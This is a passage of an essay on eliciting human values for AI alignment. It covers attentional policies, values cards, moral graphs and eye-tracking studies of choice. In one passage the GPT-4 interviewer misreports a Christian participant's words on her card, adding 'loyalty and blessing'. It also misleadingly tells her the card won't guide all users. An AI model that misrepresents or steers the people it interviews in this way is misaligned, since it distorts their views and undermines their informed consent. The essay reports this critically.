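To tell the two apart, an interviewer first asks why the policy is wise. The driver has one reason, to stay alive. The honest friend has several loosely connected reasons and suspects there are more she hasn't discovered. The interviewer then asks what the person would do if those benefits came without effort, or if a clone could do the attending instead. The driver would gladly think about something else while the clone watched the road, but the friend would want to have the honest conversations herself. Finally,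 the interviewer asks where the person's attention goes while following the policy. Someone who chooses his words carefully to keep his job also has to keep track of whether this is working, while the friend can give her whole attention to being honest.

Edelman reports that the three tests almost always agree, but he gives no figures. The appendix of his draft, which should contain a sample interview, has only a note that the interview is still to be done.

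The clone test also has trouble with Elena. The assistant that buys her eggs is already something like a clone, and she is happy to let it read the labels as long as the hens are all right. By Edelman's test, her attention to labels is instrumental. That seems correct, but an interviewer who then discarded the policy would lose the best clue to one of her values. The interviewer could instead ask what reading the labels is for and learn that she believes animals shouldn't suffer for her convenience. But this belief is about what happens to animals, and it would matter to her just as much if she never had to look at a carton again.

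Edelman concedes part of this, saying that his account leaves out one common use of the word "values", for visions of what is right for everyone and for political causes. This is a large omission for anyone building an assistant. Constitutive policies seem to fit values about how to live, such as honesty or creativity, much better than values about what should happen in the world, and an assistant that acts on someone's behalf needs to know about both.

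### Janet's job

Edelman applies the distinction to Janet, who has taken a job at a company he calls Soulcrushingjobs.com. She says it was the only way her children could eat. If she didn't work there, she would feel crushing guilt and might lose the children. She also says she believes in taking responsibility for her family. An economist who relied on revealed preferences would record that Janet prefers this job to her other options.

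Edelman would first check whether taking responsibility is a constitutive policy for her. If she has many reasons for it, wouldn't leave her family to a clone and doesn't treat looking after them as a way to get something else, he would then ask how she came across the job. If she had been looking for ways to take responsibility, she should have found a wide variety of them, only some of which would be jobs. If she had been looking for anything that would feed her children, she should have found less variety. The search for any paying job is instrumental, because it has one aim and she would be delighted if somebody else achieved it for her.

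In that case, taking the job isn't what Edelman calls a meaningful choice, one that expresses the person's values. He proposes that welfare economists and recommender systems count only meaningful choices as evidence of what is good for people. Companies then couldn't make their offers look popular by leaving people without alternatives. An interviewer could also ask Janet whether she wishes her situation had been different. Edelman thinks the answer would be useful, though he isn't sure how to work it into the calculation.

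Edelman seems right that Janet's acceptance is weak evidence in favour of the job. But the length of her list is poor evidence of her motives, because a mother with no money has few options whatever her motives are. Feeding your children because you love them is a clear case of acting on a value, even if any job would do. Here, as with Elena's labels, an instrumental policy serves something the person values deeply. Edelman's questions are better at establishing that Janet had little choice, which her employment record wouldn't show.

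### From an interview to a values card

Edelman said in 2021 that he wasn't proposing to run these interviews at the scale that economists or recommender systems would need. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman used a language model to conduct them. Their procedure, Moral Graph Elicitation, collects values from many people and combines them into something developers could use to train an AI system.

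They define a value as a set of constitutive attentional policies that a person often uses together in a certain kind of choice. A value in this sense is tied more closely to one context than a value in the ordinary sense, which guides many of a person's choices. Their example is choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with a close friend. You attend to whether it is open and whether it allows the intimacy you want, but only the second reflects something you cherish.

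A participant first picks one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. The third asks what weapons the rioters used when they stormed the US Capitol on January 6th. The participant says what ChatGPT should consider in its answer, and a chatbot running on the language model GPT-4 then leads the rest of the conversation.

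People usually start with a rule or a slogan, so the chatbot tries to find out what they attend to. It can ask about similar choices they have made, or what good thing the rule protects. If that fails, it can ask for a story from their own life, or ask about someone they admire and what that person would pay attention to. It is then instructed to check that the policies it has found are constitutive. A second prompt turns them into a values card, which has a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things to attend to. Participants can ask for changes until they are satisfied.

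This format distinguishes values that a single word would cover. Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards that could all be called honesty. One person attends to the limits of the evidence, another to how a listener might misread the message, and a third to bodily sensations that show whether she fully endorses what she is saying. In a talk, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord told the audience to ignore each card's title and summary, which the model generates, and to look at the list.

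Many participants see an existing card instead of one written only for them. Before showing a new card, the system searches the existing cards for a close match, and a language model judges whether the new card and the match express the same value. If they do, the participant says how well the existing card fits. Klingefjord and colleagues need this step because a graph in which every person had a unique value would be useless.

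### Deciding which value is wiser

The next step is to find out how the values fit together. Klingefjord and colleagues don't want to choose the most popular value, because people live in different circumstances and learn over time. They think a vote would favour the average view over the view of people who have learned the most.

So they ask which of two values is wiser in a given context. By their definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B if, once she has learned to choose by A, she no longer needs B. This may be because A makes clear what was important about B, or because A balances B with other things that matter.

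Few people could apply this definition unaided, so GPT-4 writes short stories about someone who moves from one value to another. In one, the narrator used to believe in discipline and stuck to routines, but often felt exhausted and uninspired. A chat with a friend about astronomy then led to hours of happy reading, and the narrator realised that curiosity can be a more enjoyable way to achieve things. Participants see three such stories with the cards and say whether the person in each became wiser.

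If enough participants agree that one value is wiser than another in a given context, the system draws an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. The resulting moral graph consists of scenarios, contexts, users, values and arrows, or G = (S, C, U, V, E). To find the wisest value for a context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, an algorithm devised for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if many arrows lead to it, especially from values that themselves score highly. If one participant thinks A is wiser than B and another thinks D is wiser than A, D benefits from the first participant's vote. The researchers compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the chain of referrals.

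The curiosity story shows how much participants' answers can depend on the writing. Its narrator is tired and uninspired before the change and happy after it, so it would be odd to answer that he had become less wise. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the stories may reflect the model's biases and that nobody yet knows how much a convincing story can sway participants. Researchers could test this by showing other people an equally appealing story about someone who drifts between interests until she discovers discipline.

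### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people online to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a values card. The final graph had 85 different values and 100 arrows. *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same trial, counts 71 possible arrows with enough votes to consider. The team dropped only two of these because participants disagreed about the direction.

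The main results come from a survey that participants took afterwards, in which 89.1% felt that the process represented them well. Participants also saw their own value placed between one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise, and 89% thought the placement was fair. About 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. People who had opened with a political or religious slogan, as rated by a language model, felt as well represented as everyone else.

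The team also ran two comparison studies, each with 300 people, using the method behind Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public vote on short statements about how an AI system should behave. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every survey question about legitimacy. This counts in its favour, though a friendly conversation about your life is bound to feel more personal than voting on a list of statements.

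A further result doesn't depend on how participants felt about the process. When participants chose which values would be wise to apply in their scenario, they picked cards from other scenarios about as often as cards from their own (38.3% against 38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise to new situations. The cards may instead be vague enough to suit almost any situation, a criticism that Klingefjord and colleagues make of the principles in AI constitutions.

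They also looked at 60 conversations in which a participant said she had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in this group, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of the conversations. As more votes came in, it rose to the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. They hope this means the method finds people with relevant experience without anyone naming the experts in advance, though the evidence so far is one value in one scenario.

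Klingefjord and colleagues judged the trial by six criteria: whether the result was detailed, applicable to new situations, improved by adding participants, hard to manipulate, legitimate to the public and open to inspection. None of these requires that a participant really attends to what is on her card. The trial also ended before anyone trained a model on the graph, and *OpenAI x DFT* warns that satisfaction will probably fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike.

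### Whose words are on the card?

The main objection to asking people what they attend to is that it collects statements about attention rather than measuring attention directly, so it can go wrong in the same ways as stated preferences. The chatbot can also suggest an answer that the participant then accepts.

The one complete interview that Klingefjord and colleagues publish gives some support to this worry. The participant, a Christian woman, first says that the girl should not have an abortion because it would be murder. The chatbot asks about a decision of her own. She says that in college she once thought she was pregnant, and would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. When the chatbot asks what she attends to, she says that she thinks of how others would feel, and that what stood out at the time was how scared and worried she was. Later she brings up the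 Bible as a source of guidance. The chatbot asks whether consulting it makes her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she says yes to both.

The chatbot then produces a card called "Religious Adherence". According to the card, ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. It should attend to situations where those beliefs guide their decisions, to feelings of loyalty and blessing when they follow religious principles, to actions that fit their beliefs, and to the consequences of not following them.

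She never mentioned loyalty or blessing, and the card leaves out her statement that she thinks about how other people would feel. She accepts the card, but only for Christians, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot tells her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". This is misleading at best, because the project was collecting values for a single model that everyone would use. When she objects again, the chatbot asks her to think only of her own conversations with ChatGPT. She answers "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and it thanks her and ends the interview.

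This is one conversation and a hard one, since the language model had rated her opening answer the most ideological of those on abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues regard it as a success because the chatbot got past the slogan to what she attends to. It did get past the slogan, but the resulting card would have ChatGPT support people of every religion in their beliefs, which is close to the opposite of what she asked for.

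One of their replies to the general worry is that people learn what a value directs their attention to only by living by it, so a value someone has merely picked up from a speech is hard to fake in an interview. This seems right about slogans, but it is less convincing when the interviewer can fill in the details, as a language model easily can. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Our Tech*, which describes the institute's own system, adds that the chatbot double-checks that it isn't "incepting values in people's minds", but this means that the model that might have planted the idea is also the one checking for it.

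They can also point out that people recognise themselves in the cards. Of those who got an existing card, 95% felt that it represented them well. This may be because many people share the same values, or because people readily accept any flattering description of themselves, as readers of horoscopes do. Showing participants a plausible card, chosen at random from strangers' interviews on the same question, would help to distinguish these explanations.

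*OpenAI x DFT* gives a better reply, which is that outsiders can audit how a conversation becomes a card. The published transcript shows that this works, since anyone can compare what the woman said with what the chatbot wrote. An audit can show that a card misreports the interview, but not that the person was mistaken about herself.

Edelman wrote in 2021 that describing constitutive policies takes more introspection and articulacy than stating a preference, that the information is much harder to verify, and that he wasn't sure anyone could overcome these problems. A chatbot helps with articulacy by suggesting words to people who can't find their own, but it makes verification harder, because the more of the wording it supplies, the less the card shows about the person.

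### Full-Stack Alignment

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make attentional policies part of a larger programme to align companies, markets, governments and AI systems with what people value. They argue that preference rankings are too thin for this, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had argued earlier, and that free text is no better, since a principle such as "be helpful" can mean almost anything. They propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without prescribing which values people should have. Attentional policies are one of their main examples. If a user tells an assistant that she wants to live healthily, it could find out that she attends to vitality and joy in movement, rather than start optimising her blood test results.

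They also warn that systems that represent values as free text can treat their own suggestions as proof of what users value. After a long conversation, it is hard to tell what the user would have said herself from what the model proposed and she accepted. The warning is about other people's methods, but a values card is also text that a model writes after a conversation. The card's fixed format keeps out slogans but still allows a phrase like "feelings of loyalty and blessing".

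*Full-Stack Alignment* reports no new trial of the interviews. It relies on the earlier trial with 500 Americans for evidence, and it describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical". Edelman and colleagues list several open questions, including whether attentional policies can guide an AI agent in ways that users would endorse, and how to tell real help with a moral question from subtle manipulation.

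### Checking what people report

Edelman's proposal depends on people knowing what they attend to, and psychologists have long doubted that they do. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people know more than sceptics think. Participants made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films. The options differed in nine attributes, such as size or the quality of the plot. Afterwards participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices.

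The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies with homes and 0.57 with films, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Leaving out participants who had used a single attribute lowered these figures only slightly. When Morris and colleagues described the studies with homes to 147 decision scientists, the scientists' average prediction was 0.44. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices, and could earn money for accuracy, described the participant's weights less accurately than the participant did. So people weren't just working out their weights from what they had chosen.

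This is encouraging for anyone who wants to interview people about their choices, but Morris and colleagues made the task easy. Participants knew from the start that they should watch how they were choosing, they answered straight afterwards, and they had the nine attributes in front of them. In an interview about values, people have to recall choices from years ago and name the attributes themselves. Accuracy also ranged from near-perfect to worse than chance across individuals, and none of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured explained who did well. Finally, they compared reports with choices to see whether people knew how much weight they gave each attribute, which isn't the same as how much they attended to it.

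Some economists have directly compared reported with observed attention. In *Examining the Relationship Between Visual Attention and Stated Preferences*, Balcombe, Fraser and colleagues (2017) tracked people's eyes while they made hypothetical choices between meat products whose labels showed the country of origin. The participants also said which information they had ignored. Their reports were only weakly related to where they looked. An earlier experiment, *Visual Attention And Attribute Attendance In Multi‐Attribute Choice Experiments*, found a substantial gap between reported and observed attention, and found that each added information to a model of people's preferences that the other lacked.

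These results don't prove the participants were wrong. Someone who says she ignored the country of origin may have read it and decided it didn't matter. In the earlier experiment, most people looked at most of the information most of the time, so looking at something was not enough to make it count in the decision. If what someone reports and a recording of their gaze disagree, a researcher can't assume the recording more accurately shows what that person cares about.

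How people describe their priorities may matter too. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from 1,396 people who had said how important seven qualities of AI answers were to them, such as being factual or creative, and had then rated answers from 21 language models. People who prioritised a quality favoured models that other participants saw as strong in it. But their stated priorities didn't predict how they responded to measurable features of the text meant to capture the same qualities. Concrete requests better predicted how people responded to one such feature, length. People who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. This supports Edelman's preference for specific policies over words like "honesty", at least for policies about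 something as definite as length.

None of these experiments tested a values card. Neither Klingefjord and colleagues nor *Full-Stack Alignment* reports comparing what people said in the interviews with what they later looked at or chose. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) outlines a test that would also suit the cards. Participants play role-playing games with moral dilemmas about privacy, and a language model helps write a moral profile of each player. The researchers then put the players in new scenarios and judge each profile by how accurately it predicts the player's decisions.

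An interviewer could test Elena's policies by writing them down, sending her to a shop she has never visited and seeing whether she looks for the welfare labels there. An eye tracker could help with a policy like hers, but not with one about feelings of loyalty or the limits of one's own knowledge, because those can't be seen on a shelf or a screen. Edelman mentions two other sources that don't depend on the person's own account. Colleagues could testify, since a man they all admire for his wit probably does look for witty things to say. Records of purchases or clicks might also show whether someone shops by price or by quality. Klingefjord and colleagues used neither source in their trial.

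## Choosing between snacks under an eye tracker

Researchers have studied the connection between looking and choosing most closely with snacks. Liking crisps more than chocolate is only a preference, and few people would call it important on reflection. But snacks make a good test case because people can say in advance how much they would like to eat each one. This gives researchers a measure of liking separate from gaze and choice, which nobody has for Elena and her eggs. If gaze is hard to interpret for snacks, it will be harder to interpret as a sign of how much she cares about hens.

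### A hundred choices between two snacks

Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, recruited 39 students who regularly ate junk food and asked them not to eat for three hours before the experiment. The students first rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10 by how much they would like to eat them at the end of the experiment. Each student then made 100 choices between two snacks shown side by side, taking as long as they liked, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze 50 times a second. The researchers left out snacks with negative ratings and paired only snacks rated within five points of each other. Afterwards the students ate the snack they had chosen in one random trial, which gave them a reason to choose what they wanted.

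Participants chose the higher-rated snack 78% of the time. Each extra point of difference between the snacks' ratings shortened the decision by about a fifth of a second.

For any given difference in ratings, the students more often chose the snack they had looked at for longer. They also tended to choose the snack they were looking at just before they pressed the key, unless it was much worse than the other one. Psychologists call this the last-fixation bias. The students looked left first in 74% of trials, and those who did so most often also chose the left snack more often (a correlation of 0.38), although the researchers had placed the snacks at random.

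The last-fixation bias is closely related to the gaze cascade, which psychologists had described a few years earlier. As the moment of choice approaches, people become more likely to be looking at the option they are about to choose. One early explanation was a feedback loop, in which people look at what they like and like it more because they look. Pleskac, Yu and colleagues (2023) caution in *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option's Value* that if people chose by reaching for an item, researchers would find a "hand cascade" too, and nobody would conclude that reaching for the item had made people like it.

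### The attentional drift-diffusion model

Krajbich and colleagues explain these patterns by extending an older model of quick decisions, the drift-diffusion model. In the older model, a person collects noisy evidence about two options until one of them is far enough ahead. The evidence is a running total, x, which starts at 0. If x reaches +1, the person takes the left snack, and if it reaches −1, the right one. Every millisecond, x changes by

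d(r_left − r_right) + noise

Here r_left and r_right are the two ratings and d sets how fast x moves. The noise explains why people sometimes choose the snack they rated lower. Close choices take longer because a small difference in ratings moves x slowly.

In the attentional drift-diffusion model, the snack a person isn't looking at counts for less. A number θ between 0 and 1 sets how much less. The change in x every millisecond is then

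d(r_left − θ r_right) + noise, while the person looks left

d(θ r_left − r_right) + noise, while the person looks right

If θ is 1, gaze makes no difference and the model is the same as the older one. If θ is 0, only the snack being looked at counts. Krajbich and colleagues fitted the model to half of the trials and estimated θ at 0.3, which fitted significantly better than 0 or 1. The fitted model then reproduced many of the patterns in the other half.

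Suppose Elena has rated both snacks 5, and θ is 0.3. While she looks at the left snack, x moves by d(5 − 0.3 × 5) = 3.5d per millisecond on average. While she looks at the right one, it moves by −3.5d. If she divides her time equally, these cancel out. But if she spends 60% of the time looking left, the average drift is

0.6 × 3.5d − 0.4 × 3.5d = 0.7d

If a person spends equal time looking at each snack, the average drift is d × (1 + θ)/2 × (r_left − r_right), or 0.65d for each point of difference in liking. A drift of 0.7d therefore corresponds to a difference of 0.7/0.65, or about 1.08 points, so looking left 60% of the time has the same effect as liking the left snack about one point more. If we treat the drift as steady and use the fitted values for speed and noise, Elena would choose the left snack about two times in three, although she likes both equally.

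The model also accounts for the last-fixation bias and the gaze cascade. Because x tends to move towards the snack the person is looking at, it usually reaches a barrier while they are looking at the snack they end up choosing.

The size of the effect depends on how appealing the snacks are. When Elena moves her gaze from the right snack to the left one, the drift changes by d(1 − θ)(r_left + r_right). The change is 7d for two snacks rated 5 and 1.4d for two snacks rated 1. If she dislikes both snacks, the sum is negative and the effect reverses, so the longer she looks at one, the less likely she is to take it. Gossner, Steiner and Stewart (2020), in *Attention Please!*, mention an earlier experiment that found this tendency with unpleasant items.

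### What a gaze recording leaves open

If the model is right, a researcher who knows only that Elena looked left 60% of the time can infer very little about which snack she likes more. In the 2010 data, the students looked first at the higher-rated snack only about half the time. Looks between the first and the last lasted only about 11 milliseconds longer for each point by which the student preferred the snack in view.

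Knowing what Elena chose also helps. If she takes the left snack two times in three, an analyst who assumes she looked at both snacks equally will conclude that she likes the left one about one point more. An analyst who has the gaze recording and uses the model with θ = 0.3 will conclude that she likes both equally. The recording changes the conclusion only because the second analyst combines it with her choices and a particular model.

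The conclusion also depends on θ, and estimates of θ vary a lot. When Krajbich and colleagues fitted the model to each student separately, the average θ was 0.52 instead of 0.3, which makes looking left 60% of the time worth 0.63 points. In a later study with 22 people, θ was 0.744, which would lower that to 0.29 points.

The analyst also has to assume that a rating of zero means indifference, because the predicted effect of looking depends on the sum of the ratings. If Elena had used the scale more generously and given every snack two extra points, the order of her ratings and the differences between them would be the same, but the predicted effect would be larger. The assumption may be reasonable for snacks, but it is hard to say what zero would mean for animal welfare.

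This is the modest use of attention, as a correction to choice data. The ratings measure how much people value each option independently of their choices, as cash values did in Conlon's experiment. An assistant that watched Elena buy eggs would have neither ratings nor cash values, so it would have to use the same data to estimate both how much she likes each box and how much her gaze affects her choices.

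### Looking at what one likes

Gaze and choice could be connected because people look at what they already like, because looking at an option gives it more weight in the decision, or because people look at an option once they have decided to take it. These explanations can all be partly true, but they have different consequences for measuring values. If people look at what they already like, gaze is evidence of liking. If looking at an option gives it more weight, gaze distorts the choice and an analyst should correct for it. If people look after deciding, gaze only reveals the choice a moment early.

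People have good reason to look at options they like. In *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021) worked out where a person should look if every look takes time and gives only noisy information. The best policy is to look at options that seem good but are still uncertain, since more information about a clearly bad option is unlikely to change the choice. This policy matched reasonably well where people look when they choose between two or three items.

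Experiments differ on whether value guides the first look. *Visual fixation patterns during economic choice reflect covert valuation processes* reports that value strongly influenced where two monkeys looked first, within about 150 milliseconds. In the snack experiment, students were no more likely to look first at the better snack than at the worse one. Experience might explain the difference, because the monkeys had seen some of the pictures many times, while the students faced a new pair in each trial. Elena knows her shop, so she may look straight at the free-range eggs. An observer could learn more from her gaze there than from a student's gaze in the laboratory.

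But people also look at things they don't like when their task requires it. *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* describes an experiment in which participants were sometimes asked to pick the snack they liked more and sometimes the one they liked less. In both cases, they looked more at the snack they were asked to pick. Similarly, if Elena is checking which eggs to avoid, she may look longest at the ones from caged hens.

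*Looking Time Predicts Choice but Not Aesthetic Value* adds a case in which liking was irrelevant to the question. Participants rated the beauty of some objects and later chose which of two looked more organic. They spent 35% of the time looking at the object they chose and 29% looking at the other. Their beauty ratings made no significant difference. A system that treated long looks at AI-generated images as approval could be wrong whenever users were looking for something other than beauty.

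### Changing where people look

To find out whether looking affects choice, researchers need to change where people look. Some flash a distracting cue, some vary how long each option is visible, and some ask for a decision once the person has looked at one option for long enough. Others have used this last method with moral questions.

A simple version of such an experiment arises naturally when a person or animal can't know what it is about to look at. In *Monkeys exhibit human-like gaze biases in economic decisions*, the options stayed hidden until the monkeys moved their eyes, so an option's value couldn't have drawn the first look. The monkeys still favoured the option they saw first, as if it were worth about half a drop of juice more.

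Pleskac and colleagues tried to separate the effect of attention on value from its effect on perception. Attention makes things look brighter or more vivid, so an apparent effect on value might be an effect on perception. They showed 61 people two fields of flickering dots. Half chose between the fields for a reward that depended on how many dots the chosen field would show next. The others judged which field had more dots on average. Before each trial, a red dot flashed for 67 milliseconds on the left, on the right or in the centre. Participants knew that its position was unrelated to the right answer.

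The flash influenced people anyway. Moving it from one side to the other shifted the point at which they were equally likely to pick either field by 11 dots when choosing for a reward and by 8 dots when judging numbers. The fields had between 110 and 150 dots on average. People also looked longer at the side where the dot had flashed, and this difference was larger when they were choosing for a reward.

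In a second experiment, with 63 people, the two fields appeared one after the other in the same place, so nobody had to move their eyes. Participants favoured the field they saw for longer. Increasing a field's share of the viewing time from a third to three quarters shifted their answers by about 39 dots for rewards and 33 for judgements. Pleskac and colleagues conclude that attention increases an option's value even without eye movements.

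Their comparison also shows that much of the effect may have little to do with value. The flash had almost three quarters as much influence on people who were only judging numbers as on the other group, and viewing time had more than four fifths as much. Pleskac and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining difference may partly come from the rewards, because one group's reward depended on a single draw and the other's on an average. The dots were worth money only because the researchers assigned them a value, so the experiment can't show that looking at something makes people care about it.

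In *A causal role for the right frontal eye fields in value comparison*, Krajbich, Mitsumasu and colleagues (2021) used magnetic pulses to dampen activity in the right frontal eye field, a brain region that helps to control eye movements and attention. Participants first rated 148 foods. Then 23 of them received the pulses over this region, and 22 received them at the top of the head for comparison. Everyone then made 180 choices between pairs of foods they had rated within one point of each other. In some pairs both foods were very appealing, and in others both were only slightly appealing.

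In the comparison group, looking time affected choice more for the appealing pairs, as the attentional drift-diffusion model predicts. This difference disappeared in the group with the dampened eye field, although the pulses had no detectable effect on how long people looked at the foods. The estimate of θ was 0.902 in that group and 0.744 in the comparison group, which means that gaze affected choices less in the group with the dampened eye field.

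This is useful evidence because a magnetic pulse doesn't suggest to participants which side they are supposed to choose, as a flashing dot might. But the groups were small, and the evidence for a difference in θ depends on the analysis. The difference was clear when the researchers compared the estimates for individual people (p = 0.007). When they compared the groups as a whole, the model gave an 89% probability that θ was higher after stimulation, and the range of plausible differences included zero.

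Even if looking makes people more likely to choose something, they needn't like it more. Li and Ma (2021), in *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice*, suggest that people dislike uncertainty and that looking reduces it. In their model, the appeal of a snack is

U = μ − A × σ

where μ is the person's best estimate of how much they would enjoy it, σ is how uncertain they are and A is how much they dislike uncertainty. Looking longer may raise or lower μ, but it always reduces σ. This model fitted the 2010 data better than the original attentional model, though worse than a version of the attentional model in which the barriers move closer together over time.

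Gossner and colleagues show mathematically that attention can increase demand even when preferences don't change and shoppers don't dislike uncertainty. In their model, a shopper examines products one at a time and takes the first one that seems good enough. Several products might pass if she examined them for long enough, so drawing her attention to one makes her more likely to choose it, even if it is worse than the others. The result depends on her being free to buy nothing. If she has to take something and chooses by ruling out bad products, drawing attention to a bad one can get it ruled out sooner.

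Someone who wants to know what Elena values should therefore be careful about inferring it from choices she made after a long look. The packaging may have held her attention, and the extra sale may be no evidence of how much she likes the eggs.

### Two failed predictions

*Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026) tested two further predictions of the attentional drift-diffusion model, which Krajbich had helped to create 16 years earlier. It reanalysed six studies of food choice, including the original one. Participants in these studies first valued 70 to 147 foods, by rating them or saying how much they would pay, and then made 100 to 240 choices.

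In the model, the effect of gaze grows with the sum of the two ratings, so the last-fixation bias, the tendency to choose the snack looked at last, should be stronger when both snacks are appealing. Zylberberg and colleagues sorted the trials into five groups by the sum of the ratings and estimated how strongly the last look predicted the choice in each. Simulations of the model showed the expected increase. But in the four studies with suitable data, the bias either didn't change significantly or became weaker as the snacks became more appealing.

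The other prediction is that people look at the chosen snack for longer, relative to the other one, when they choose the snack they rated lower. Suppose Elena has rated the left snack 6 and the right snack 4, and θ is 0.3. The average drift is 4.8d towards the left snack while she looks left, and 2.2d towards the right snack while she looks right. On average, the evidence favours the right snack only if she looks at it for more than 69% of the time. Noise can also lead her to choose it, but if she does, she probably looked at it a good deal. She can choose the left snack without looking at it for especially long.

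Zylberberg and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind in any of seven comparisons (p > 0.13 in each), although simulations of the model had shown a clear effect. The comparisons came from six studies, one of which had participants pick their preferred food in one version and the food they didn't prefer in another.

Ratings may not match what people want when they choose. Elena may have given the crisps a 6 and the chocolate a 4, then fancied chocolate ten minutes later. Taking the chocolate would wrongly look like a choice against her preferences. Frequent changes like this would blur the difference that Zylberberg and colleagues were looking for. They tried a version of the model in which each snack's value varied randomly from trial to trial, but it fitted no better than their other attempts. They accept that noisier ratings, or people paying attention to different qualities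 of a food at different times, might still explain part of the result.

They also tried a model that gives the snack in view a fixed bonus, whatever its rating, and two models in which people direct their gaze as efficiently as possible, including the one by Callaway and colleagues. These models also wrongly predicted how looking time relates to whether people's choices match their ratings.

### When the eyes follow the decision

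Zylberberg and colleagues then considered a model in which gaze has no influence on the choice. Evidence builds up as in the older drift-diffusion model. Once it reaches a barrier, the person has decided but still has to press a key. Eyes are usually faster than hands, so the person's gaze often moves to the chosen snack before they press the key and stays there, which is called post-decisional gaze.

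Suppose Elena settles on the crisps after one and a half seconds. In the model, her eyes move to the crisps about a third of a second later on average, unless she is already looking at them. If her finger takes half a second to press the key, her last look before the press will usually be at the crisps. In some trials her eyes will be slower than her finger, and her last look will be at the other snack.

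This produces both a last-fixation bias and a gaze cascade without any effect of gaze on choice. The eyes jump to the chosen snack at a different moment in each trial, so the average over many trials rises gradually. Because the jump happens after the decision, its timing doesn't depend on how appealing the snacks were or whether the choice agreed with the ratings. The model therefore reproduces both results that the attentional model got wrong, even though Zylberberg and colleagues had fitted it using only choices and response times.

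It also led to a new prediction that, if some eye movements are slower than the key press, people should become even more likely to look at the chosen snack just after pressing the key. Most participants did spend a larger share of the time looking at it in the 200 milliseconds after the key press than in the 200 milliseconds before. The design of the task may have contributed, because in most of these experiments the rejected snack disappears once the person has answered, and people may look at the chosen one in anticipation.

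Post-decisional gaze might also explain why people look at the worse snack when their task is to reject one. On this account, they look at whichever snack they have selected, whether to eat it or to reject it.

Changing where people look usually has only a small effect on what they choose, which also supports this explanation. Zylberberg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which such experiments typically changed the chance of choosing an option by about 2 to 4 percentage points from 50%. In the example with two snacks rated 5, the attentional model with θ = 0.3 predicts a change of about 17 points when Elena looks left 60% of the time. An experiment may change looking times by less than that, so the comparison is rough. But if much of the looking in ordinary snack experiments happens after the decision, a model that treats all of it as a cause of the choice will overestimate the effect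 of gaze.

However, looking time predicted choice more strongly in the data than in the new model. The first look is especially hard to explain. When people looked only two or three times, a longer first look made them more likely to choose that snack, though in the model it should have made no difference. In these cases, some of the connection between gaze and choice seems to arise before the decision.

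The model also explains why people choose faster between two snacks they like only if evidence is noisier when snacks are more appealing. The attentional model explains the faster choices without an extra assumption. More noise should also lead to more mistakes, but Zylberberg and colleagues acknowledge that people choose more accurately between highly valued options. A third of a second is also a long delay between a decision and an eye movement. In monkeys trained to answer with their eyes, the movement comes only about a tenth of a second after the decision.

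In a model that combines the two, gaze influences the decision at first and follows it afterwards. The combined model did better with the last-fixation bias but still predicted more looking at the chosen snack when people chose against their ratings. It also underestimated the effect of the first look. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that gaze before a key press probably reflects both processes, but none of the models they examined fits all the data.

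Other evidence makes it unlikely that gaze only follows the decision. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* reports that gaze amplified signals of accumulated value in parts of the frontal cortex. In the magnetic stimulation study, total looking time had a stronger effect for appealing foods, but in the reanalysed studies the last look did not have a stronger effect for them. These last two results may be compatible, because the last look is the one most likely to come after the decision, while total looking time includes earlier looks that could have influenced it.

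The last looks before a choice are the most closely connected with it, but many of them may only reflect a decision already made, which makes them hard to use as a measure of what people like. If an assistant treated Elena's final look at the free-range eggs and her purchase as separate pieces of evidence, it would count one decision twice. Discarding the last half-second of looks would remove some of this double counting, although nobody can see from outside when she decided. In the snack experiments, the remaining looks would show little about which snack people liked.

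### Does gaze affect a person's choices consistently?

People differ in how strongly their gaze is connected with their choices. Of the 39 students in the 2010 experiment, 35 had an estimated θ below 1, but the estimates varied, with an average of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If these differences last, an analyst could estimate each person's θ once and use it to correct later choices.

In *Attention and Choice Across Domains*, Smith and Krajbich (2018) tested whether the differences carry over from one kind of choice to another. Most of their 44 students chose between snacks, between gambles for snacks, between gambles for money, and between ways of dividing money with the next participant. Those whose choices were strongly connected with their gaze in one task tended to show the same in the others. The connection was also stronger in people with more "tunnel vision", measured by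 how much worse they did at spotting a detail when it was farther from where they had been told to attend.

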